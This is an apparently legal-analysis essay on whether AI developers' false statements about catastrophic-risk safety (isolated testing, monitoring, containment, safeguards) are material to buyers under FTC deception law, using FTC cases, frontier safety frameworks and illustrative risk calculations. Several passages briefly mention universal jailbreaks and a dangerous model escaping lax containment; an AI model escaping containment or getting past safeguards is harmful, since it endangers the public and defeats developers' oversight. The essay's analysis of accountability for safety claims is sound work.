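# Materiality of Catastrophic-Risk Safety Claims to Buyers of AI Products

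## The legal test and the claims at issue

In American consumer-protection law, a misleading statement counts as deception only if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a buyer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. This requirement now matters for artificial intelligence because frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a great deal about how they test, contain, monitor and limit models that could cause mass harm. To treat a false statement of this kind as deception, a regulator has to show that it matters to the people and firms who buy AI products, and it is not obvious that it does.

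The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC (1983) drew together decades of cases on the word "deceptive" in a letter to Congress, the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented, but the Deception Statement has lasted. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992 (Fair, 2019), and the FTC (2016) restated its test in one sentence when issuing a later enforcement policy. State attorneys general also enforce state deception statutes.

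### Three elements

Under the Deception Statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

A representation is express if it directly states the thing that turns out to be false, and implied if reasonable readers infer that thing from a statement that does not say it. The makers of Listerine, for instance, printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" on the label directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that the two lines together implied that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. A seller can also mislead buyers by leaving out a fact that would have corrected a false impression.

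The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions", so it does not have to produce a deceived customer. It also does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, because none of the three conditions refers to intent. A company that sincerely believes a false claim about its own laboratory can still violate Section 5. Intent matters only as evidence, since a seller who knew that a claim was false, or who meant readers to take an implied message from it, presumably expected the claim to affect them.

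The reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the audience that a claim reaches or targets. This standard protects sellers from eccentric readings. In the FTC's example, a baker does not become liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's viewpoint, so it would judge a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously.

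The remaining element is materiality. The FTC defines a material misrepresentation as one "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". The word "conduct" extends the test a little beyond the purchase itself. A 1982 complaint against Volkswagen, for example, concerned inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could only have affected what owners did with a car they already had. If buyers prefer one product to another, the agency does not ask whether they have good grounds, and it quotes with approval a legal treatise that counts "more-or-less sentimental considerations" among the things an ordinary person may regard as important. By the same rule, a real difference between two products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect what people choose.

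The statement also equates materiality with harm. On this view, consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". According to Fair, this means in practice that a claim must be material, but the agency need not prove actual injury.

For catastrophic risk this equation has two consequences, and they pull in opposite directions. No catastrophe has to happen. A customer who would have bought a rival's model had the truth been known suffers the relevant injury on the day of purchase, even if the careless developer's models never hurt anyone. On the other hand, the size of the danger does not by itself make a claim material. Suppose a developer lies about its precautions and a disaster follows, but no buyer would have behaved differently had the developer told the truth. Then the lie was not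 deceptive under Section 5, whatever other laws the developer broke. (The ban on *unfair* practices in the same section is a separate test.)

### Four types of safety claim

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the gravest damage that advanced AI might do, and its two examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A catastrophic-risk safety claim is a company's statement about how it tests, contains, monitors or limits models that could do harm on roughly that scale. There are four types of these claims, which differ in how closely they relate to what the customer pays for.

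Product claims are the closest. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that the model's successor had "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", shortly before giving the price. "Safe" is vague, and how much a reasonable buyer reads into it depends on the rest of the page. Further down the June announcement, Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards. The FTC reads an advertisement as a whole, so this qualification counts in the company's favour, but a qualification does not always correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

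Process claims concern how a company makes its product rather than how the product performs for the buyer. In the same announcement, Anthropic says, "We extensively red-teamed our classifiers". (Red-teaming a system means attacking it to find its weaknesses; the classifiers are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.) Its supporting details include an outside bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. That testing concerns safeguards on a model the customer will use, but other process claims are more remote from the buyer. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the heading on research includes a promise to "contain models in sandboxed environments", meaning computing environments sealed off from the outside, and the heading on internal use continues "test alignment, closely monitor behavior". Much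 of this work happens before a model goes on sale, and some of the models may never be sold.

A buyer also cannot check such a claim by using the product. The FTC is more hesitant to bring cases over goods that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie about them. A chatbot subscription is fairly cheap and renews every month, but using the chatbot doesn't show a buyer where the developer kept the model during testing. The desire for repeat business therefore only weakly deters false process claims.

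The third type is the conditional commitment, which developers usually make in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed in that first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on.

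In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, Anthropic lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, it separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its promise to hold back is now narrower. It says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained,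 and Anthropic promises to match their precautions.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

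A conditional promise is harder to prove deceptive than a statement of present fact. The FTC does list failure to perform promised services among the practices it has found deceptive, and it treats a statement of opinion as actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it. But Anthropic itself judges whether its conditions are met, and it describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic also keeps revising the framework. The July version is the ninth, and five of the nine date from 2026. A buyer who relies on a framework would have to specify which version they relied on and how they interpreted the condition.

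Assurances to governments are the least connected to the sale. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. On a page about AI policy, OpenAI promises to "work with other frontier labs to advance frontier AI standards". OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* offers legislators proposals on cybersecurity and commits the company to supporting calls for government action. Officials are the most likely readers of these documents, though anyone can read them.

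The types overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a sentence written to satisfy a regulator may also be a process claim. Sorting the claims by type shows what a buyer would have to care about for a given claim to be material: the model, the company's conduct, a promise about the future, or the company's dealings with the state.

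### An invented claim, and the difficulty

Real statements come with disputed facts, so it helps to have a simple invented one. Suppose a developer publishes this sentence:

> We test our most capable models only in isolated environments under constant monitoring.

Suppose too that the developer instead runs some of its tests on machines connected to the internet, and that nobody monitors them for long stretches. The state makes a similar allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, claiming that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled its customers and the public.

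The invented sentence is an express process claim, and it is false. "Only" and "constant" are definite words that an inspector could check, so a defence of puffery looks weak. A reasonable reader would take the sentence to mean what it says. Two of the three elements are therefore fairly easy to establish, and the main question is whether the claim is likely to affect what a buyer does.

The legal test concerns a buyer's decision about a product, and the general importance of a subject does not satisfy it. This creates a difficulty for claims about catastrophic risk. If a developer tests a dangerous model carelessly and the model escapes, or someone steals it, the harm falls on everyone, including rivals' customers and people who have never used AI. A customer who leaves the careless developer for a careful one therefore gets no private protection. A false claim about a tyre's grip is different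 because it endangers the driver who buys the tyre.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including which safeguards they adopt and how they test them. If that is right, the invented claim concerns something of great consequence. But Anthropic, explaining why it gave up its earlier unilateral commitment, wrote that from society's point of view "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". One company's precautions determine only part of that risk, and one customer's subscription determines a much smaller part of those precautions. The gravity of the danger therefore does not establish that the claim is material. Buyers may still care about it, since people do pay for things that bring them no private benefit, and the FTC does not require their reasons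 to be good ones.

The FTC presumes that several kinds of claim, including express claims, are material unless the seller produces evidence against it. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may ask for extrinsic evidence that buyers care, meaning evidence from outside the claim itself. The three kinds it names are a higher price for the product with the advertised feature than for an otherwise comparable product without it, a reliable consumer survey, and credible testimony.

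The price argument comes from a case over Anacin, a branded painkiller whose active ingredient was ordinary aspirin. The FTC agreed that a large price gap between Anacin and plain aspirin would have been another ground for finding materiality, since it would suggest that people were paying extra for a special ingredient they believed Anacin contained. To apply this argument to the invented claim, a regulator would need two models of similar ability, one from a developer known to isolate and monitor its tests and one from a developer known not to, and a price difference that nothing else explains. A survey would have to show that customers want isolation and monitoring enough to affect which model they choose. Testimony might come from a purchasing manager who rejected a supplier for not isolating and monitoring its tests.

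## When the law presumes that a claim matters to buyers

In most deception cases the FTC can presume that a claim matters to buyers, so it does not have to prove this with a price comparison, a survey or a witness. The Deception Statement allows this presumption for four kinds of claim: express claims, implied claims that the seller meant to make, claims and omissions that the seller knew to be misleading, and claims about health, safety or the central characteristics of a product. The FTC developed its reasons for the presumption in cases about painkillers, air conditioners and tyres, and some of those reasons do not apply to statements about catastrophic risk.

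### Express claims

The FTC presumes that every express claim is material. It bases this presumption on *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision about a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The Court reasoned that a business willing to promote its products presumably believes consumers are interested in what it tells them, and rejected the state high court's view that a monopolist's advertising told customers little of value. The case concerned free speech, but the FTC uses this reasoning as a rule of evidence. A seller usually knows its customers better than a regulator does, so if it pays to tell them something, the FTC infers that they care about it.

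The Court's assumption holds only "in the absence of factors that would distort the decision to advertise". The Court found no such factors in that case, even though the advertiser was a regulated monopoly, which suggests that the Court meant the condition for unusual situations. The FTC quotes the condition without explaining it.

The reasoning works well for a line on a product launch page. Anthropic mentioned Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards just before the price, and a company has little reason to use that space for something it thinks its customers will ignore.

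A frontier safety framework is a harder case, because a developer might publish one without believing that any customer cares. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and that legal duty is a very clear distorting factor. A developer could also publish one just to help with hiring, since some researchers would refuse to work for a careless developer. Investors may want to see that the company has thought about its legal exposure. If any of these motives is enough by itself, publication is not evidence that the developer thinks its customers care.

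This argument has limits. SB 53 obliges a developer to publish a framework, but the developer chooses most of the wording and could have described its precautions more modestly. Customers can also be among a document's audiences. More importantly, the FTC's presumption has no exception for documents that are not advertisements. In 2015 the FTC applied it to a line in the privacy policy of Nomi Technologies, a company that tracked shoppers' phones for retailers, and few people would consider a privacy policy promotional. A developer would therefore probably have to raise the *Central Hudson* condition as part of its rebuttal, and could not expect it to stop the presumption from arising. The developer's argument would be much weaker if its sales staff had copied the same sentence into a pitch to customers.

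### Implied claims that the seller intended

The FTC does not automatically presume that implied claims are material. In endnote 48 of the Deception Statement, it promises "special caution" in making sure that they are. But if there is evidence that the seller intended the implied message, the FTC infers materiality. The maker of Anacin, for instance, had set out to distinguish its painkiller from aspirin, and the FTC took this as a strong sign that the true ingredient would matter to buyers.

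Internal marketing documents often supply the evidence of intent. *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, which a federal appeals court decided in August 2000, concerned Doan's, a range of pills for back pain. In 1987 the brand's new owner, Ciba-Geigy, ran a marketing study which concluded that Doan's had a weak image and would benefit from "positioning itself as a more effective product". For the next eight years the company advertised that Doan's worked on back pain and contained an ingredient found in no other over-the-counter painkiller. Both statements were true, but together they implied that the ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals, and the company had no evidence of such superiority. The FTC found that the company had intended the implied claim, and presumed that the claim was material.

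A developer that writes at length about its precautions may want readers to conclude that it is more careful than its competitors. If a regulator found a marketing plan recommending that the company present itself to business customers as the safest laboratory, the plan would be the same kind of evidence as Ciba-Geigy's study. A memo about how to reassure legislators would be weaker evidence. It would show that the developer intended the implied claim, which is all the presumption's wording requires, but not that the developer expected the claim to help sell its products.

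### Known falsehoods and known omissions

The FTC also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that an ordinary consumer would need omitted information to evaluate the product. Its stated reason is that the manufacturer "intended the information or omission to have an effect".

That reason doesn't specify whom the seller meant to affect. The FTC cites as authority a passage on fraud in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The passage concerns someone who lies to get another party to agree to a contract. A developer that lies about its testing to prevent a new law also means to influence someone, but that person is a legislator. So a developer's knowledge that its claim is false supports an inference that the claim matters to buyers only if buyers were among the people it wanted to persuade.

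The words "should have known" create a different problem, because a negligent seller did not intend to mislead anyone. They matter a good deal for large developers, where the people who write the safety page do not configure the test machines. If the engineers knew that a machine had internet access but the writers did not, the company at least should have known that its claim was false. The presumption would then apply, though the FTC's reason for it would be weak.

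When a case rests on an omission, a regulator must show that the silence misled customers before materiality comes up. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), the FTC's lawyers alleged that a company selling unmarked craft goods in Alaska had led customers to believe that Alaska Natives made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because its lawyers had not shown that customers believed this. Of the cases the FTC cites, this one comes closest to a dispute about an AI process claim, because it concerned how a product was made. Similarly, if a developer says nothing about where it tests its models, a regulator would need evidence that customers assume the testing is isolated.

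### Whose safety?

The last presumption appears to fit catastrophic-risk claims best. The FTC considers a claim material if it significantly involves "health, safety, or other areas with which the reasonable consumer would be concerned". Its wording is progressively weaker for other kinds of information. It will presume that information about a product's central characteristics is material, "depending on the facts". Information about durability, performance, warranties or quality is "likely" to be material, and another agency's finding about the product "may" be. In the Doan's case the appeals court listed all of these together as presumptively material, but a developer's lawyers would cite the FTC's original wording.

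That wording is not limited to the buyer's own safety, but the cases the FTC cites concern things that buyers would experience themselves. They include an air conditioner's ability to cool a room on extra hot, humid days, a tonic that relieved tiredness only in the small minority of cases caused by a lack of iron, and a correspondence course whose students could not work out what they would owe in tuition. The only case the FTC cites for safety is *Firestone* (1972), about tyres.

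*Firestone* gives some support to a broader reading, because a burst tyre can kill people in other cars and the FTC did not exclude them. It described the issue as "the safety of respondent's product" and called that a matter of great significance to consumers. But the driver who bought the tyre was in danger too, so the FTC did not have to decide whether danger to strangers would have been enough. It would have to decide that in a case about an escaped model, which endangers the developer's customers no more than anyone else.

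A neighbouring part of the FTC Act suggests that a claim is about product safety if it concerns the consequences of using the product. In defining false advertisements for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, Congress told the FTC to consider omitted facts about consequences that may result from "the use of the commodity", without specifying who has to suffer them. By analogy, a claim about safeguards that stop customers from getting help with a biological weapon would be a claim about product safety, even though the victims would be strangers. A claim about how the developer contains an unreleased model would not be, because the danger exists whether or not anyone uses the product on sale. The presumption would therefore cover many claims about products but exclude many about developers' processes.

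A regulator could fall back on the phrase "other areas with which the reasonable consumer would be concerned", which is broad enough to include human extinction. But this argument would be circular, because the regulator would need evidence that reasonable consumers are concerned about catastrophic risk when they choose a chatbot, and a presumption is supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

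### How sellers try to rebut a presumption

The FTC says it will always consider "relevant and competent evidence" against a presumption. Its 1999 opinion on Doan's described the hurdle for rebuttal as fairly low. A seller can dispute the fact that triggers the presumption, for instance by showing that the claim had nothing to do with health, or it can offer direct evidence that buyers do not care about the claim. If the evidence is good enough, the presumption no longer applies and the FTC has to weigh the whole record. In practice, sellers have found it difficult to rebut the presumption.

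Kraft tried to rebut the presumption with surveys. In the 1980s it advertised that each slice of Kraft Singles cheese contained five ounces of milk. The FTC found that the advertisements made two implied claims that were false or unsupported. One was that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, when processing removed about 30% of it. The other was that Singles had more calcium than most imitation slices. For the comparison with milk, the FTC relied on evidence rather than a presumption. It cited Kraft's own surveys, in which 71% of respondents called calcium an extremely or very important factor in their decision to buy Singles. It also noted that Kraft kept running the advertisements despite warnings from its own advertising agency and a television network, and that a Kraft executive credited them with the growth of the business.

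Because Kraft had intended to convey the comparison with imitation slices, the FTC presumed it was material. The FTC added that sales had risen even though Singles cost 40% more than the imitations. Kraft responded with consumer surveys, but the FTC found them insufficient, partly because they offered too few possible answers. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld both findings in 1992. The decision allows for the possibility that a better survey would succeed. It also suggests that a developer's own behaviour can count against it, for example if its sales team insisted on keeping a safety claim after engineers warned that it was wrong.

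Novartis, which inherited Doan's through a merger, argued instead that the superiority claim could not have mattered to buyers, because Doan's market share had grown little or not at all during a campaign that cost about $65 million. In response to the company's evidence, the FTC looked beyond the presumption and found the claim material on the full record, which included experts from both sides and numerous consumer and market studies. The appeals court affirmed in *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*. In a footnote, Judge Henderson rejected the market-share argument, reasoning that a material claim does not become immaterial just because the seller "unsuccessfully advertised" it.

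The footnote confuses two elements of deception by defining a material claim as one likely to mislead, but its conclusion is sensible. A brand's share can stay flat because competitors improved, and it might have fallen without the claim. An AI developer would therefore gain little by showing that subscriptions did not rise after it published its safety framework. The rule does favour the regulator, who can use rising sales as evidence of materiality, as the FTC did against Kraft, while the seller cannot disprove materiality with flat sales alone.

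The Nomi case is closer to a dispute over a safety framework, because it concerned one sentence in a document that few customers read. Nomi's privacy policy promised that shoppers could opt out of tracking through its website or at any retailer using its technology. The website option worked, but the in-store option did not exist. The FTC voted three to two to accept a settlement, and the majority relied on the presumption that express claims are material.

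Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that Nomi's own figures rebutted the presumption. About 3.8% of the people who visited the privacy policy page had opted out online, while the rate for other online services was typically below 1%. Wright inferred that people who disliked the tracking had used the easier online option, so the lack of an option in shops probably hadn't changed anyone's behavior. The majority replied that the figures did not show why the other visitors had not opted out, and that some of them might have been planning to do so in a shop. Both inferences are plausible. The commissioners disagreed about how much evidence it takes to rebut a presumption, and because Nomi settled, no court decided the point.

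ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues in a white paper (2017) on the case that the FTC uses the presumption to avoid having to show materiality, and in effect never lets evidence rebut it. This goes too far as a general description, since the FTC did examine the evidence in the Doan's litigation. The criticism fits settlements better, because a company that settles avoids the cost of a trial but gives up the chance to have a judge look at its figures.

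### Slogans

No presumption of materiality makes mere puffery actionable. Strictly speaking, puffery concerns whether a claim misleads anyone, but it overlaps with materiality because praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously will not affect what they buy. In *Pfizer* (1972), the FTC described puffery as claims for which neither it nor the consumer "would expect documentation". Exaggeration alone does not make a claim puffery. When a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC treated the phrase as actionable because it added credence to the seller's other inflated claims that the antenna was superior.

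The word "safe" can be a vague boast or a factual promise. A Firestone advertisement headed "The Safe Tire" told readers that they would get a safe tyre however little they paid, and that tyres had to pass the company's inspections before leaving the factory. The FTC found that this implied that every tyre was free of defects, which Firestone could not guarantee. Describing the inspections made "safe" sound like a factual promise. An appeals court upheld the finding in 1973, and it was enough that roughly 15% of the public read the advertisement this way.

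Current AI marketing contains both sorts of language. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) classes "Meet your thinking partner," "Like an expert in your pocket," and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. It is hard to imagine what documentation would prove that a chatbot is a thinking partner. Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure" is harder to classify, though by itself it is probably too general to be false. It starts to resemble Firestone's headline if it appears next to an account of outside testing, as the claim that Fable 5 was safe for general use did.

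### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

These slogans come from an unusual attempt to apply deception law to the whole AI industry. On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a nine-page proposal, published in the Federal Register as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to produce it, and the commissioners approved it by a vote of 2–0 (FTC, 2026).

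The FTC argues that AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output they can within technical and resource limits. A company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological objective would therefore be deceiving its customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the FTC is not targeting ordinary hallucinations, meaning errors that arise from a model's technical limitations. The FTC would accept a prominent disclosure as a cure, but not fine print in the terms of service.

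In endnote 48, Sayyed objects that the FTC inferred an implied claim from the varied marketing of several companies, then presumed it was material for the whole industry. Sayyed accepts a presumption of materiality for intended claims and for claims about performance, efficacy, health or safety, but not for other implied claims, which the FTC promised to treat with special caution. Sayyed thinks the FTC may well be able to prove materiality here, since people may care whether a system is answering their question or promoting a hidden agenda. But Sayyed argues that the FTC should prove it case by case, particularly if the alleged distortion affects only some answers on contested topics.

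The FTC could reasonably reply that the accuracy of a chatbot's answers is a central characteristic of the product. If so, one of the recognised presumptions already applies. This reply depends on defining the implied claim broadly, as a promise of accuracy. If the claim is instead that the developer has no undisclosed objectives, it is less like anything the FTC has previously presumed material, and Sayyed's objection is stronger.

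The evidence about consumers is also thin. The FTC relies on a figure that more than 90% of users accept AI outputs without checking them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces this figure to a *Forbes* column citing Anthropic's research. As Sayyed points out, the figure may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they expect about how developers train the systems. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly note in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims.

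Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also make an argument that could help a regulator in a case about catastrophic risk. They contrast xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's promise of safety, and say that developers compete on these differences and that consumers "select among them accordingly". If that is true, a claim to be the safer developer is material to some buyers. But their only evidence is the marketing, which shows what the developers think will sell. The presumption that express claims are material rests on the same inference, but the marketing does not show how buyers actually choose.

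The proposal does not address catastrophic risk directly. According to Sayyed, the FTC exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity, and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. But a regulator could easily extend the proposal's method by collecting statements about responsible development from several companies, inferring that the whole industry promises to contain dangerous models, and presuming that the promise matters to buyers. Sayyed's objection would then be stronger, because containment during testing is further from what a customer pays for than accurate answers are.

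The proposal has little legal weight so far. At the end of August 2026 the Federal Register still listed it as a proposed statement with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would create no new obligations. It would describe for companies how the FTC intends to use Section 5. Sayyed notes that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret statutes like the FTC Act without deferring to an agency's view.

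### The invented claim under each presumption

The hypothetical developer promised to test "only in isolated environments under constant monitoring" while some of its test machines were online and unmonitored. The promise is an express claim, so the FTC could presume that it is material. If the promise appeared on a pricing page, the developer would have little to say against the presumption. If it appeared in a safety framework, the developer could argue that it published the framework because SB 53 required it to, not because it believed customers would care. The FTC would answer that no law required the developer to promise that it tested "only" in isolated environments or that monitoring was "constant".

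The FTC might also want to challenge what readers infer from the sentence, such as that this developer is more careful than its rivals. To use the presumption for intended implied claims, it would need evidence, like Ciba-Geigy's marketing study, that the company wanted customers to draw that inference.

The developer also should have known that the sentence was false, since its own engineers knew which machines were online. The presumption for known falsehoods therefore applies, even if the person who wrote the sentence believed it. The developer could respond that it was only trying to reassure officials, which is a logical answer to the FTC's reasoning about intended effects, but few companies would want to make that argument in court.

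The safety presumption probably does not apply, because the claim concerns machines that customers never touch and the danger does not come from using the product. It might apply if the machines held customers' data, because a lapse in monitoring would then threaten them as customers. The isolation of test machines is also not obviously a central characteristic of a service that people buy to write text or code.

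The FTC could therefore begin its case without a survey, relying mainly on the fact that the claim is express. The developer would then look for evidence that customers are indifferent. It might produce web logs showing that hardly any of them opened the framework, which is close to Wright's argument in Nomi, but customers could still have heard the claim from a salesperson or a news report. A careful survey would weaken the FTC's case more if it showed that customers still chose the same model after learning the truth about the tests. The FTC could then no longer rely on the claim being express, and would have to show that individual buyers care about a danger they share with everyone else.

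## Whether a risk shared by everyone can matter to one buyer

A sceptic can accept that catastrophic risk is grave and still doubt that any sensible customer would choose a chatbot because of it. One customer's money has almost no effect on the danger, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The numbers below make this argument easier to assess, but they are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true figures.

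### What one subscription changes

Suppose a developer's lax testing adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The developer earns $20 billion a year, and a customer pays $240 for a year's subscription. Suppose also that the added risk rises and falls in proportion to revenue, so that each subscription accounts for its share:

> ($240 ÷ $20 billion) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1.2 in a trillion

Suppose the catastrophe would certainly kill the customer, who values their own life at $10 million (they would pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death). Taking their money elsewhere is worth $0.000012 to them, or about a thousandth of a cent, which is too little to make anyone switch. But if they count a million lives at the same rate, it is worth $12, or 5% of the price, and many people would switch between two similar services for that much.

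| Assumption | Value of moving one subscription |
|---|---|
| Customer counts only their own life | $0.000012 |
| Same, but lax testing makes catastrophe certain | $0.12 |
| Customer counts a million lives at the full rate | $12 |
| Customer counts a million lives at a thousandth of the rate | $0.012 |
| Customer counts eight billion lives at the full rate | $96,000 |

The probability of catastrophe makes little difference to a selfish customer. Even if lax testing made disaster certain, their subscription's share of it would be worth only 12 cents to them. The gap between the sceptic's figure and the $12 comes entirely from how many other people the customer counts and how much weight they give them. The last row is a reason not to take these figures too literally, because hardly anyone behaves as if moving one subscription were worth $96,000.

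These figures also depend on assuming that risk is proportional to revenue. If the customer moves to an equally careless rival, there may be no benefit. But a developer might reform completely after losing just 1% of its revenue. Each of the roughly 830,000 customers who left would then account, on average, for a hundred times as much risk as in the calculation above. That would raise the $12 to $1,200, but the selfish customer's stake would still be only about a tenth of a cent.

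The sceptic is right about buyers who think only of their own survival, but legal materiality depends on what buyers are likely to do, and the FTC takes their preferences as given. A regulator could argue that buyers care how a company makes its products, that they treat careful testing as a sign of a better product, or that they refuse to pay for conduct they think wrong.

### Caring about how a product is made

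*Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004) gives the fullest account of the first argument. Kysar, a law professor, examined why people care about facts that leave no trace in the product, such as a factory's working conditions or the pain an animal suffered. He thought these concerns were mostly coherent and no different in kind from other tastes that markets serve without question, though regulators, trade lawyers and companies often dismissed them as illegitimate or confused.

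One of Kysar's examples is close to catastrophic risk. In 1990 Congress required a warning label on products made with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A product made with these chemicals could be indistinguishable from one made without them. The damage to the atmosphere was spread across the whole world, and one purchase made practically no difference to it. The Environmental Protection Agency still expected the label to let buyers express a preference and so push manufacturers towards substitutes. This is weak evidence about buyers, however, because manufacturers phased out the worst chemicals so quickly that the label mattered less than the agency had anticipated.

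Kysar also addresses the sceptic's argument as a free-rider puzzle. A shopper who wants better factory conditions does best to buy the cheap shirt and let other people pay for the improvement, yet people pay extra for timber from well-managed forests and for fairly traded coffee. Kysar's explanation is partly that people care about strangers. In one classic experiment, more than three-quarters of subjects chose to split $20 evenly with another person rather than keep $18 of it. Kysar's other explanation is that buying can resemble voting, because people value expressing a view even when it will not change the result. Psychologists have found that people prefer to have a say in a decision even when they know it has already been made.

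How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. The subjects who split the $20 knew exactly what the other person would get, whereas the customer in the calculation buys a 1.2 in a trillion reduction in risk. Sales figures are also hard to interpret. American sales of organic dairy products grew more than fivefold between 1994 and 1999, but as Kysar notes, people buy organic food partly to avoid pesticide residues, which is a concern about the product itself. Shoppers usually see a fair-trade label when they choose a product, while few chatbot subscribers see anything about the machines on which the developer tested it. The examples make it plausible that some AI buyers care about containment, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many care enough to pay for it.

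### Safety practice as a sign of quality

A buyer who does not care about harm to strangers might still want to know how a developer runs its tests, because a company that leaves test machines online and unmonitored may be equally careless with its customers' files. To that buyer, a claim about testing is evidence of how the company will handle their own files.

The sums are much larger than the private stake in catastrophe. Suppose careless security adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a leak that would cost the customer $500, for an expected loss of $5 a year. If learning about the lax testing makes the customer 10 percentage points more confident that the developer's security is careless, the news is worth 50 cents a year to them. That is small, but about 40,000 times the sceptic's figure. For a firm that gives the model access to its source code, a leak might cost millions of dollars.

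The inference may not be sound. The team that isolates test machines may have little to do with the team that protects customer data, and a developer could be excellent at one task and poor at the other. Some precautions against catastrophe even make the product slightly worse for honest users, for example when a filter meant to stop weapons research blocks a biology student's question. Under the FTC's rule on preferences, though, a regulator needs evidence that buyers draw the inference and that it affects what they choose, whether or not it is sound.

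The FTC has also long treated false evidence of quality as deceptive in its own right. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company could not show television viewers a fake test of its product, even if the product really did what the company said, because the false impression of seeing an actual test was itself material. By analogy, a developer that made up a round of safety testing could not defend itself by proving that its model was safe. The analogy is strongest for tests of the model on sale, because Colgate-Palmolive offered its test as proof of a claim about the product. A statement about where a developer keeps its unreleased models may not be evidence about anything the customer is buying.

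### Refusing to pay for wrongdoing

Some buyers do not think about consequences. Kysar gives the example of people who avoid chocolate made with cocoa that enslaved children harvested. Some of them hope to help the children, but others accept that their purchase changes nothing and do not want to be complicit. The calculation above does not apply to this motive, because someone who refuses to fund wrongdoing refuses whether their share of it is a hundredth or a trillionth. People who keep kosher likewise are not trying to change how anyone else produces food.

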